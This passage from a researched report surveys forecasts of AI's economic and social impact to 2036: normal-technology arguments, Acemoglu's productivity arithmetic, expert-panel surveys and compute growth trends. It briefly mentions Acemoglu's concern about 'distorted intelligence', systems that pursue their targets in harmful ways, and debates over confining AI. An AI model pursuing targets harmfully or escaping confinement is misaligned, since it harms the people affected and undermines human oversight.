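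Like Kulveit and colleagues, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that competing firms would keep having a person properly check every decision. They expect more and more jobs to consist of instructing and supervising AI systems. So even in the future they describe, a large share of individual decisions might take effect without human review. People would keep control by setting limits on what AI systems may do. Competition could put pressure on those limits too, though Narayanan and Kapoor expect badly controlled AI to make too many errors to be good business.

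Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that people can control AI also assumes that AI won't be much more capable than people who use AI. They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why evolution should have brought people close to the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that human skill comes from tools, data and training, and that chance limits every forecaster. If AI clearly beat well-equipped teams at both tasks, their confidence that people can keep it confined would be much harder to justify.

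### AI as a social technology

Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, also doubt that AI will displace institutions. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they compare language models with markets and bureaucracies, which let millions of people coordinate by simplifying a complicated world. A price summarizes what traders need to know about a product, and a census category summarizes a household. A language model does something similar with an enormous body of writing.

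Every such summary leaves things out, and the omissions favour some people over others. In 19th-century Chicago, traders sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. The owners of grain elevators mixed good grain with poor until the blend just qualified for a higher-priced grade. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how. Farrell and Shalizi expect similar conflicts over AI, in which people may find it even harder to describe what the system has ignored.

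Farrell and Shalizi devote much of their essay to arguing against the idea that AI could replace government officials. Soon after Donald Trump's second election victory, a person close to DOGE, the project to shrink the federal bureaucracy, told one of them that firing experts wouldn't matter because human-level AI would arrive in 2026. They reply that officials often have to choose between goals that can't be measured on the same scale, as the War Production Board did between military and civilian needs. It is hard to train a model to make the best choice when nobody agrees how to score the answer. Models also work best on common cases. An official facing an unusual case may rethink what a rule is for, while an algorithm applies the boundary it has already learned, sometimes with great confidence.

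This argument is more about how well AI would govern than how soon governments will use it. Human officials can't find the best trade-off either, so they settle for an acceptable one, and AI might do the same. Farrell and Shalizi think AI could perhaps automate some bureaucratic processes completely, but they decline to predict the overall outcome. They say DOGE used language models for open-ended government tasks, often very badly. This suggests that poor results don't always prevent adoption.

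### What changed by November 2026

On 10 November 2026, the day the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, written with the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). The three call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think human and organisational change will do more to set the pace.

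Kapoor and colleagues now also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed. If someone predicts that superintelligence will quickly cure nearly all diseases, a sceptic may answer that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the trials but want to know how to make drug testing faster, for example by doing more of it in computer simulations. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor said that keeping AI under control required no drastic policy. In the new essay, Kapoor and colleagues say that adapting to advanced AI will take "dramatic institutional change". If reformers succeed, AI's effects could arrive sooner than the history of electricity suggests.

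The authors have also changed how they treat AI that automates AI research. They gave it little space in the 2025 essay because they thought better AI design couldn't remove obstacles that lie outside AI. That September they added a footnote saying that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved self-improvement. Measuring progress towards self-improvement is now first on the agenda of their new research organisation, STABL. They doubt that current agents can do open-ended research, as opposed to tasks with checkable answers.

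### What the view predicts for 2036

Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to describe the world of 2035, because they think human and political choices could lead to very different futures. They also attach no probabilities to their predictions. They were more definite in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a November 2025 joint statement with three *AI 2027* authors. All five agreed that AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

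In the statement, Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if developers build and deploy "strong AGI" within ten years. The term here means AI that can do virtually everything people can, as well as the best of them but faster and more cheaply. The ten years end about a year before December 2036.

Narayanan also predicts that generative AI will mediate most knowledge work, as the internet does now, and notes that the internet took a few decades to reach that role. This suggests that in 2036 offices will use AI heavily and some occupations will see large effects, but the main economic gains will be still to come. That would count as substantial influence if the term means measurable effects. The essay *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* objects that automation as broad as Narayanan describes would be nothing like the internet, even if it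 came gradually.

In the joint statement, both sides expected the world in early 2029 to look basically as it did in 2025. The AI Futures Project's new dates are hard to reconcile with that expectation, so events before 2029 could favor one view over the other much sooner than either side thought.

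## The view that the economic effect will be small

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, expects AI to add less than 1% to productivity over ten years. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he thinks organisations will absorb AI slowly, but his forecast comes from a short calculation that anyone can redo with other numbers. He published it in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), which circulated as a draft in 2024.

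### The growth-accounting rule

The calculation treats the economy as a list of tasks, such as laying bricks, answering customers' calls and checking invoices. Suppose a country spends $100 on the labour and equipment behind everything it produces, and $5 of that goes on checking invoices. If AI makes checking invoices 20% cheaper, the country can produce the same output for $99. It can spend the spare dollar on producing more, so output from the same resources rises by about 1%. This gain is the task's share of total cost (5%) multiplied by the saving (20%).

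Adding up all the tasks that AI affects gives the general rule:

gain in productivity ≈ s₁c₁ + s₂c₂ + … = S × c

Here s₁ is the first task's share of total cost, c₁ is the fraction by which AI cuts that task's cost, and so on. S is the affected tasks' combined share of total cost, and c is the average saving on them. The equation is a version of Hulten's theorem. "Productivity" means total factor productivity (TFP).

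Acemoglu calculates S by multiplying the share of work that AI could do by the fraction of that work worth automating. He calculates the saving c by multiplying the cut in labour costs by labour's share of all costs, because AI that saves an accountant's time doesn't make the accountant's office cheaper.

MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists Daron Acemoglu's values. AI could do 20% of work, and 23% of that is worth automating, so AI affects 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of work. It cuts labour costs by 27%, and labour's share is 53.5%, so the average saving is 0.27 × 0.535 = 14.4%. The productivity gain is therefore 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07% a year. The abstract of his draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), gave an upper limit of 0.71%. The same calculation produces that figure if labour's share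 is 57%.

Acemoglu thinks even this is too high, because the early trials of AI covered tasks that are easy to learn, whereas much other work depends on context and has no objective measure of success for a model to learn from. His own figure is about 0.55%, which he repeated in a June 2026 interview with Fortune. In *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Acemoglu still expects companies to automate only about 5% of tasks profitably in the near term, raising GDP by 1 to 1.5%.

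### Projections that use the same method

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, extends Acemoglu's rule to estimate when the gains will arrive. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon 2025) projects that AI will raise productivity and GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. The boost to annual growth rises from 0.01 percentage points in 2025 to 0.18 in 2030 and peaks at about 0.2 in 2032, then fades as companies run out of tasks worth automating.

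Arnon's projection of a small effect assumes that AI will improve beyond its 2025 level. In it, the average saving in labour costs rises from 25% to 40% over the coming decades, and the affected share of GDP rises from just under 10% to about 15%. These improvements are slow compared with the progress of AI agents since 2025.

Other official bodies also expect modest gains. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has estimated that AI could add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 2026). A later OECD study put the gain in labour productivity, or output per hour or per worker, at 0.4 to 1.3 points a year in the countries most exposed to AI. The US Congressional Budget Office also expects a modest effect, according to Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?* But the top of the OECD's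 range for TFP is more than eight times Acemoglu's figure and would raise TFP by about 6% over a decade.

The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula in 2024 and got a gain about ten times as large as his. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, uses a similar approach for three scenarios that run to 2030.

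| Projection | Work AI could do | Part of it automated | Saving on that work | Gain in TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% in ten years |
| Arnon | 40% | 23%, rising later | 25%, rising to 40% | 1.5% by 2035 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 6.8% in ten years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 26% | 0.7% in six years |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 36% | 3.1% in six years |
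| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 55% | 13.4% in six years |

Even the modest scenario reaches Acemoglu's ten-year gain in six years. But Korinek and colleagues chose their inputs to illustrate possible futures, so the higher rows aren't evidence that Acemoglu's inputs are wrong.

### How well the inputs have aged

Acemoglu's figure for how much work AI could do goes back to a study by Eloundou and colleagues, who judged what GPT-4, a model from 2023, could do with suitable software around it. They sorted tasks into five categories, and Arnon attributes the whole gap between Acemoglu's 20% and Penn Wharton's 40% to how the two studies read and weighted these categories. Eloundou and colleagues gave tasks of which AI could do 50 to 90% a score of 0.5 for convenience. Acemoglu took the score to mean that AI could do exactly half of each task, so he left the category out. He also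 gave tasks of which AI could do 90 to 99% a weight of 75%, while Penn Wharton uses 95%.

*AI Economics* (2026) reports that a more recent measure, based on Anthropic's data on how workers use its Claude models, also gives a figure of 18 to 20% of wages. But this measure covers only present use, which can grow, while Acemoglu's 20% was meant to cover everything a model could do.

The 23% figure is the weakest input. It comes from a 2024 study by Svanberg and colleagues of whether firms would save money by replacing workers' visual inspection with computer vision, which is software that interprets images. A firm that wants a language model to draft contracts can rent an existing one, so its costs are quite different. Arnon's projection starts from the same 23%.

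Acemoglu got the 27% saving by averaging two early experiments. In one, writers using ChatGPT worked about 40% faster, and in the other, call-centre staff with an AI assistant resolved 14% more issues an hour. Arnon's newer list of seven studies has a similar average, about 25%, but the studies measure different outcomes. The results include a 56% gain in speed at a programming task and an 8% rise in job applicants' chances of being hired after an algorithm helped with their CVs.

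All these studies tested AI that helped with short pieces of work, or systems much weaker than today's agents. If an agent completes a day's programming and a person spends an hour specifying and checking it, the time saved is about 90%, rather than 27%. *AI Economics* reports that Anthropic's usage data imply a much larger time saving than Acemoglu's. But people tend to use AI for tasks it is good at, so usage data probably exaggerate the average saving. Trials can also exaggerate it. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* points out that many trials instruct participants to use the tool and train them in it, which employers often don't do.

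### Recalculating with larger values

If AI affects 40% of work within a decade and saves 30% of its cost, productivity rises by 0.40 × 0.30 = 12%, or about 1.1% a year. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) puts US productivity growth over the last decade at 1.8% a year, so an extra 1.1 points would be easy to notice.

| Case | Share of work affected | Saving on it | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
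|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's values | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07% |
| Larger saving only | 4.6% | 30% | 1.4% | 0.14% |
| Larger share only | 40% | 14.4% | 5.8% | 0.56% |
| Both | 40% | 30% | 12% | 1.1% |

The share of work that AI affects matters most because it has the most room to grow. It could in principle rise more than twentyfold. Even if AI did its tasks for free, the saving would rise less than fourfold, from 14.4% of the cost to labour's full 53.5%. The share of work affected also explains most of the difference between Acemoglu's result and Aghion and Bunel's.

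The values in the last row would be hard to reach. A 30% saving in total cost means cutting labour costs by about 56%. If AI could do 60% of work, as Aghion and Bunel assume, companies would have to automate two-thirds of that work within ten years. Better models help with the cost savings, but how much work companies automate depends largely on diffusion, the issue Narayanan and Kapoor raise.

National statistics can't yet show which forecast in the table is closest. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, finds that AI's effect on aggregate productivity is small so far and that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. These findings fit both Acemoglu's forecast and much higher ones, since hardly any of them predicted that AI would transform output by mid-2026.

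### What the rule leaves out

The rule covers only doing existing tasks more cheaply. A new product, such as a treatment for a disease that had none, doesn't reduce the cost of any existing task. Arnon acknowledges that Penn Wharton's projection omits new products and tasks, changes in quality, and AI's effect on innovation.

Faster research could be the largest omission, because it can raise productivity growth year after year. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* says that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole economic effect but dismisses this channel in a single sentence. It suggests that even a fairly mild change, with more fields using large amounts of computing to make advances, could double the rate of productivity growth. If that rate rose from 1% to 2% a year, productivity after ten years would be about 10% higher than it would otherwise have been, a gain about 15 times Acemoglu's estimate. But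 discoveries take time to become products, so research that speeds up in 2031 might add little to output by 2036.

Capital accumulation also makes the effect on GDP larger than the gain in TFP. When productivity rises, new machines and buildings earn more, so firms invest in more of them. In the standard growth model, output eventually rises by roughly the TFP gain divided by labour's share of income. With a labour share of 60%, Acemoglu's 0.66% becomes 1.1%, in line with his range for GDP, and the recalculated 12% becomes 20%. Spread over ten years, a 20% gain would add about 1.8 points to annual growth and bring US growth to around 4 or 5%. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider that a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, although they expect AI's capabilities to explode.

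One of the rule's omissions works in the opposite direction. The rule holds each task's share of spending fixed, but people may spend less in total on a task that becomes very cheap. Work that AI hasn't made cheaper, such as nursing or construction, then makes up more of the economy, and further savings on the cheap tasks add little. The OECD's researchers think this could hold down the overall gain.

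### Acemoglu's replies

Acemoglu accepts that automation can bring large gains, but only if machines do the work much better or more cheaply than people. He told Fortune that huge gains would require AI close to artificial general intelligence, which he doubts is near. Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Any ‘huge productivity boom’ from AI will take longer than tech expects* that in April 2026 Acemoglu also rejected Amodei's and Altman's predictions of widespread automation within a few years.

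He returned to the subject in July 2026 in the essay *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, which the Chinese site Huxiu published in translation. He expects AI to be able to take over less than 5% of work completely in the next ten years. As a cautionary example, he cites Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a dictation program that was already 95% accurate in 1997. Consumers gained almost nothing from it for two decades because of company takeovers, poor choices of market and compatibility problems. The example shows that an accurate product can fail to spread, but one program is weak evidence about a technology that more than a billion people already use.

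Daron Acemoglu's low estimate leaves out new tasks, the omission he takes most seriously. He argues that large gains would come from AI that lets workers do things they couldn't do before, and compares it to podcasts, which expanded the demand for news. Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker?* (2026) describes his call, with the economists David Autor and Simon Johnson, for "pro-worker" AI that makes human skills more valuable. In MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, he says that better uses of generative AI could bring bigger gains but that the industry isn't focusing on them. His estimate therefore partly reflects his criticism of what companies choose to build, and it would be too low if they chose differently.

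His view of current models is harder to defend. His estimate has stayed at about 0.55% since 2024, while AI's time horizon on software tasks has grown more than twentyfold since March 2025. His distinction between easy and hard tasks has held up better, because AI has improved most on tasks where a computer can check the answer.

### Small gains in output and large influence

AI could do a substantial share of a country's work and still raise productivity only slightly. If it took over 10% of all work and did it for 6% less, productivity would rise by only 0.6%. Acemoglu himself warns that widespread automation can bring little gain if the machines are barely cheaper than people. Workers could still lose their jobs, and AI could be making many of the decisions they used to make.

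Some kinds of influence hardly appear in GDP. A chatbot that changes how people vote adds no more to output than one that suggests recipes. A cyberattack may even raise measured output when companies pay to repair the damage.

Despite his low estimate, Acemoglu agrees that AI is "potentially very important and transformative" in an October 2026 exchange collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026). He argues that democratic institutions should therefore decide its direction. He also worries that developers are producing "distorted intelligence", meaning capable systems that pursue their targets in harmful ways. Gans, an economist who disagrees with much of this, describes Acemoglu's remedy as confining AI to safe areas of use, much as laboratories confine dangerous pathogens.

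## What panels of experts and forecasters expect

The views so far each come from a few people who have defended them in public. Surveys can show how common each one is among people who study AI, economics or forecasting. In the two most detailed recent surveys, experts think AI will probably matter at least as much as electricity by 2040, but economists expect growth to stay close to its recent rate.

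### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts new questions each month to AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a tested record of unusually accurate predictions. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) summarises answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at think tanks.

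In the eighth wave of its survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to reach each level of the Technological Richter Scale by 2040. On average, experts gave 35% for level 8, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10, which adds up to a 70% chance of at least level 8, the level of electricity and the internet. Superforecasters gave 34%, 23% and 8.5%, and the public expected less. The chance of reaching level 8 by December 2036 must be somewhat lower, because the forecasts run to 2040, four years later.

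The institute had asked the same question in the summer of 2025, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The average level that experts expected rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people (74%) stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% went up by more than that and 11% went down by more than that. But the share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%.

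The panel is more cautious about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of human professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the occupation's useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier. This implies roughly a 20% chance by 2039 (80% × 25%), and a lower chance by the end of 2036. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

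This definition is demanding, since AI could transform accounting, law and programming and still not meet it if it lagged in one other desk job. The experts can therefore expect great influence by 2040 and AGI a decade later without contradicting themselves.

Their answers about time horizons suggest that they didn't expect current rates of progress to last. At 80% success, a stricter standard than the usual 50%, the best model's time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but gave even odds of reaching eight hours only by 2030. On those figures, the time horizon would more than double in about eight months and then take at least three years to grow another 2.4-fold. Superforecasters expected eight hours in 2028. The experts would probably expect AI to have more influence by 2036 if they assumed that progress continued at its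 late-2026 rate.

LEAP also covers effects that barely show up in national output. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The experts gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2035, which implies a roughly 31% chance by then. They also expected Americans to report $70 billion in cybercrime losses in 2031 if AI progress is rapid and $46 billion if it is slow, compared with nearly $21 billion in 2025.

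### Economic forecasts for slow and rapid progress

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average. Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030.

| Scenario | Research | Software | Physical work |
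|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | AI handles half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | Robots unload dishwashers in some homes |
| Moderate | Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | AI handles almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Robots wash dishes as fast as people, and robotaxis drive anywhere people can |
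| Rapid | AI does years of research in months or even days | AI surpasses all freelance software engineers | Robots can help in any home or factory |

The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, whether or not anyone uses it. Economists gave the slow scenario an average probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters were more sceptical, giving slow progress 45% and rapid progress 13%. The public gave the three scenarios 41%, 41% and 18%. AI experts also considered rapid progress the least likely, and the middle half of them put it between 5% and 20%.

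Respondents then gave an overall forecast for the US economy and a separate forecast for each of the three scenarios. The table shows each group's median forecast for average annual GDP growth over five years, both overall and in the rapid-progress scenario.

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, if rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
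| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The overall forecasts are close to the average growth rate in the five years to 2025, which was about 2.4%. They are still fairly optimistic compared with the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues used for comparison, eight of which expect only 1.9 to 2.1% for 2025–2029. The economists also expect TFP to grow by 1.2% a year to 2030, about 0.2 points faster than in 2025. That increase is roughly three times Acemoglu's estimate of AI's contribution, although other causes may account for some of it.

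The economists' growth forecast for this decade is 0.8 percentage points a year higher if AI progress is rapid. Ten years of that extra growth would make the economy about 8% larger than it would otherwise have been. That would be a large and measurable effect, but far from the 30% annual growth that some researchers have discussed. The economists are also much less certain about growth under rapid progress, with a typical range for the late 2040s of 1% to 7%.

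Rapid progress would change work more visibly. In January 2025, 62.6% of American adults had a job or were looking for one. Economists expect this share to fall to 61% by 2030, or to about 59% if progress is rapid. Rapid progress would lower it to 55% by 2050, and Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million of the lost jobs to AI. The economists expect unemployment of only 5 or 6% in every scenario, which implies that most people AI permanently displaces would stop looking for work and so not count as unemployed. Under rapid progress, workers' share of national income would fall from 55.5% in 2025 to 52% in 2030 and 45% by 2050.

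Economists most often cited slow diffusion to explain why very capable AI would raise growth so little. Their examples of technologies that spread slowly were cars, personal computers and, like Narayanan and Kapoor's, electricity. They also expected an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of chips and energy to hold growth back.

LEAP's experts, most of whom aren't economists, expect faster growth. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert forecast 5% growth in advanced economies in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and gave a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more. The 5% forecast is close to what the AI experts in the other survey expect for the United States.

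### What the experts disagree about

Two economists who forecast different growth rates may disagree about how capable AI will become. They may also agree about that and disagree about what capable AI would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues measured how much each kind of disagreement matters with a variance decomposition, which divides the total spread in a set of forecasts among its causes. Each economist had given a range as well as a best guess, so the calculation also includes how unsure individual economists are. The results for GDP growth to 2030 were:

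| Cause of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth at a given level of AI progress | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth at a given level of AI progress | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about how fast AI will progress | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about how fast AI will progress | 0.3% |

Disagreement about AI's economic effects therefore contributes about 50 times as much as disagreement about its progress. The pattern is similar for 2050 and for employment. This result contradicts a 2025 analysis by Cunningham, who concluded that people who argue about AI and growth mostly disagree about AI's progress.

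Economists disagree about how fast AI will progress. The middle half of them gave the slow scenario a probability between 17% and 60%. The result means that this disagreement hardly affects their growth forecasts. An economist who gives rapid progress a 20% chance should expect only about 0.1 percentage points more growth than one who gives it 7%, because the typical economist thinks rapid progress would add only about one point. Growth forecasts differ far more among economists who all assume rapid progress, with the middle half ranging from 2.9% to 4.5%.

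The method also misses some disagreement about AI. Karger and colleagues had to combine the slow and moderate scenarios, so when one economist expects slow progress and another moderate, the calculation counts their difference as one about economics. The effect is probably modest, since the median growth forecasts for those two scenarios are only 0.6 points apart. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may also have interpreted "rapid" differently. The survey may also have missed people who expect the most extreme progress. The AI Futures Project, which expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, disagrees with these economists about both how AI will progress and what effects it will have.

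Among economists, at least, granting that AI will keep improving at current rates would leave most of the dispute about growth unresolved.

### How wording changes the answers

LEAP's first report misstated one of its most quoted results. It said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, but the institute had asked experts what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of events.

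The two numbers can differ a lot, as titotal shows in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. She should then expect an average of 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36% of panellists to choose "rapid". At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted to misreading the question, so nobody can be sure what the 23% means.

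The institute corrected the wording in the report and in its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. It defended the question's design by arguing that it can score a forecast of a future vote, whereas people may never agree whether progress was "rapid". titotal accepts that the error affected one question out of 18 and doesn't change the report's other results. Karger and colleagues also asked respondents what a panel of experts would decide, but they asked for probabilities, so their figures are closer to a direct answer.

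A second objection applies to both surveys. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) argues that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress, which could lead respondents to treat impressive abilities as the minimum. One of LEAP's researchers replied that respondents who expected even slower progress could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached the level described in that scenario.

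The complaint has become weaker since then, at least for intellectual work. In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems even in 2030, but AI systems have already solved some famous problems in mathematics. The complaint still has merit for robots, because forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus didn't expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032.

Older surveys show even more clearly that wording affects forecasts. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when AI would outperform people. The median answer was 2047 when the question was about all tasks and 2116 when it was about automating all occupations, although a system that could do every task could presumably do every job. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the two sets of answers, but the combined date would still depend on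 how much weight each wording gets.

Starting figures may also affect forecasts. LEAP's median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, while the economists in the other survey expected 10%. The surveys used different estimates for 2024, 4.1% and 3.35%, but the respondents' professions also differed, so the starting figures can't explain the whole gap. Karger and colleagues suspect that their respondents relied too heavily on past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently.

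### Who answers

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts to take their survey. Of these, 147 (3%) completed it, and 121 of those met the criteria for inclusion. The economists who took part were younger, less experienced and more often male and European than those invited, and only two came from the group of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates. Giving more weight to responses from underrepresented experience levels and regions made little difference to the main results, but weighting can't correct for unmeasured traits. People willing to spend eight hours on forecasts about AI may take the subject more seriously than colleagues who turned down the pay of $100 an hour.

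The earlier survey by Grace and colleagues was much larger but drew on a narrower field. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that it covered researchers whose work had appeared at prominent AI conferences or in prominent AI journals. These researchers know how AI works but have no special knowledge of how hospitals or banks adopt it. LEAP's mixture of professions is better suited to a question about influence, though "the median expert" depends partly on how many people the institute recruits from each profession. Think-tank staff made up 35% of the experts in LEAP's second wave.

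Subject expertise may improve forecasts less than people expect. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. On the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate.

### How the forecasts have turned out

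AI has advanced faster than the panels expected on most questions about what it can do. On 8 May 2026, before the eighth wave closed, METR published a time horizon of 3.1 hours at 80% success for Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours.

In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of the problems in a hard programming test in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. That was about five years earlier than forecast, though the test had only 15 problems, so the model solved just five. Experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three older tests.

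The largest surprise came in mathematics. In its second wave, in August and September 2025, LEAP asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a few famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Murphy and colleagues report a forecast of a 60% chance by 2040. It happened in September 2026, when OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an AI-generated proof, with a computer-checkable version, that the standard equations for fluid motion can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) covered the result the same day.

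An event coming early doesn't make a 60% forecast wrong, but if the chance were the same every year, 60% by 2040 would mean only about 6% in the first year. Other forecasters did worse. Todd reports that a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for solving a problem of this kind. Todd's own estimate was a 7% chance by December 2027.

Forecasts of use and revenue were also too low, though by less than those on mathematics and programming. Most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd puts it at $100 billion by July.

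The panels have done better on the wider economy. Todd finds that most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. This only mildly supports their forecasts for 2030 and beyond, because a technology that spreads slowly at first can still have large effects later.

The people surveyed update their views about AI. LEAP panellists who answered the scenario questions in February 2026 thought rapid progress more likely than respondents to Karger and colleagues' survey did, but their economic forecasts were almost the same. The panels' record is thus a good reason to expect AI to become capable sooner than their median dates, but a much weaker reason to raise their growth forecasts, which depend mainly on how quickly firms and public bodies would use such AI.

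## Whether computing power can keep growing for ten years

The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expected shortages of chips and energy to hold back economic growth. The same shortages would hold back AI, because developers have made models more capable partly by training them with ever more computing power. The computing power used for training can't keep growing at the present rate until 2036, so the useful question is when its growth will slow and by how much.

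### Where the growth comes from

A model's training compute is the product of three quantities:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second on each chip × length of the run

Developers have increased training compute by connecting more chips, buying better ones and training for longer. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020. If that continues, the total computing power of the chips used in a run must grow about 3.6 times a year for training compute to grow fivefold a year.

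The table gives Epoch AI's rates as of November 2026 and what each would amount to over a decade.

| What is growing | Growth per year | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× | 9.8 million× |
| Cost of training them | 3.5× | 276,000× |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold | 2.5× | 9,500× |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 54× |

These rates are consistent with each other. If a developer spends 3.5 times as much each year and each dollar buys 1.49 times the performance, its compute grows 5.2-fold a year. With the same gain in performance per dollar, 2.5-fold annual growth in the computing power sold implies that buyers spend about 68% more on chips each year.

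None of these rates is exact. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for yearly growth in training compute is fourfold to sixfold, which compounds to between a millionfold and 60 millionfold over a decade. Since early 2025, Epoch AI has had only limited data on closed models, whose developers keep the details private. Performance per dollar improves in jumps. According to Epoch AI, it rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to a new generation of chips from Nvidia, the largest designer. The computing power sold grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown more slowly since. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant.

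### When one training run would need every new chip

Suppose the largest training run needs 1% of the computing that a year's new AI chips could do in a year. At current rates, its share doubles every year:

share after t years = 1% × (5 ÷ 2.5)^t = 1% × 2^t

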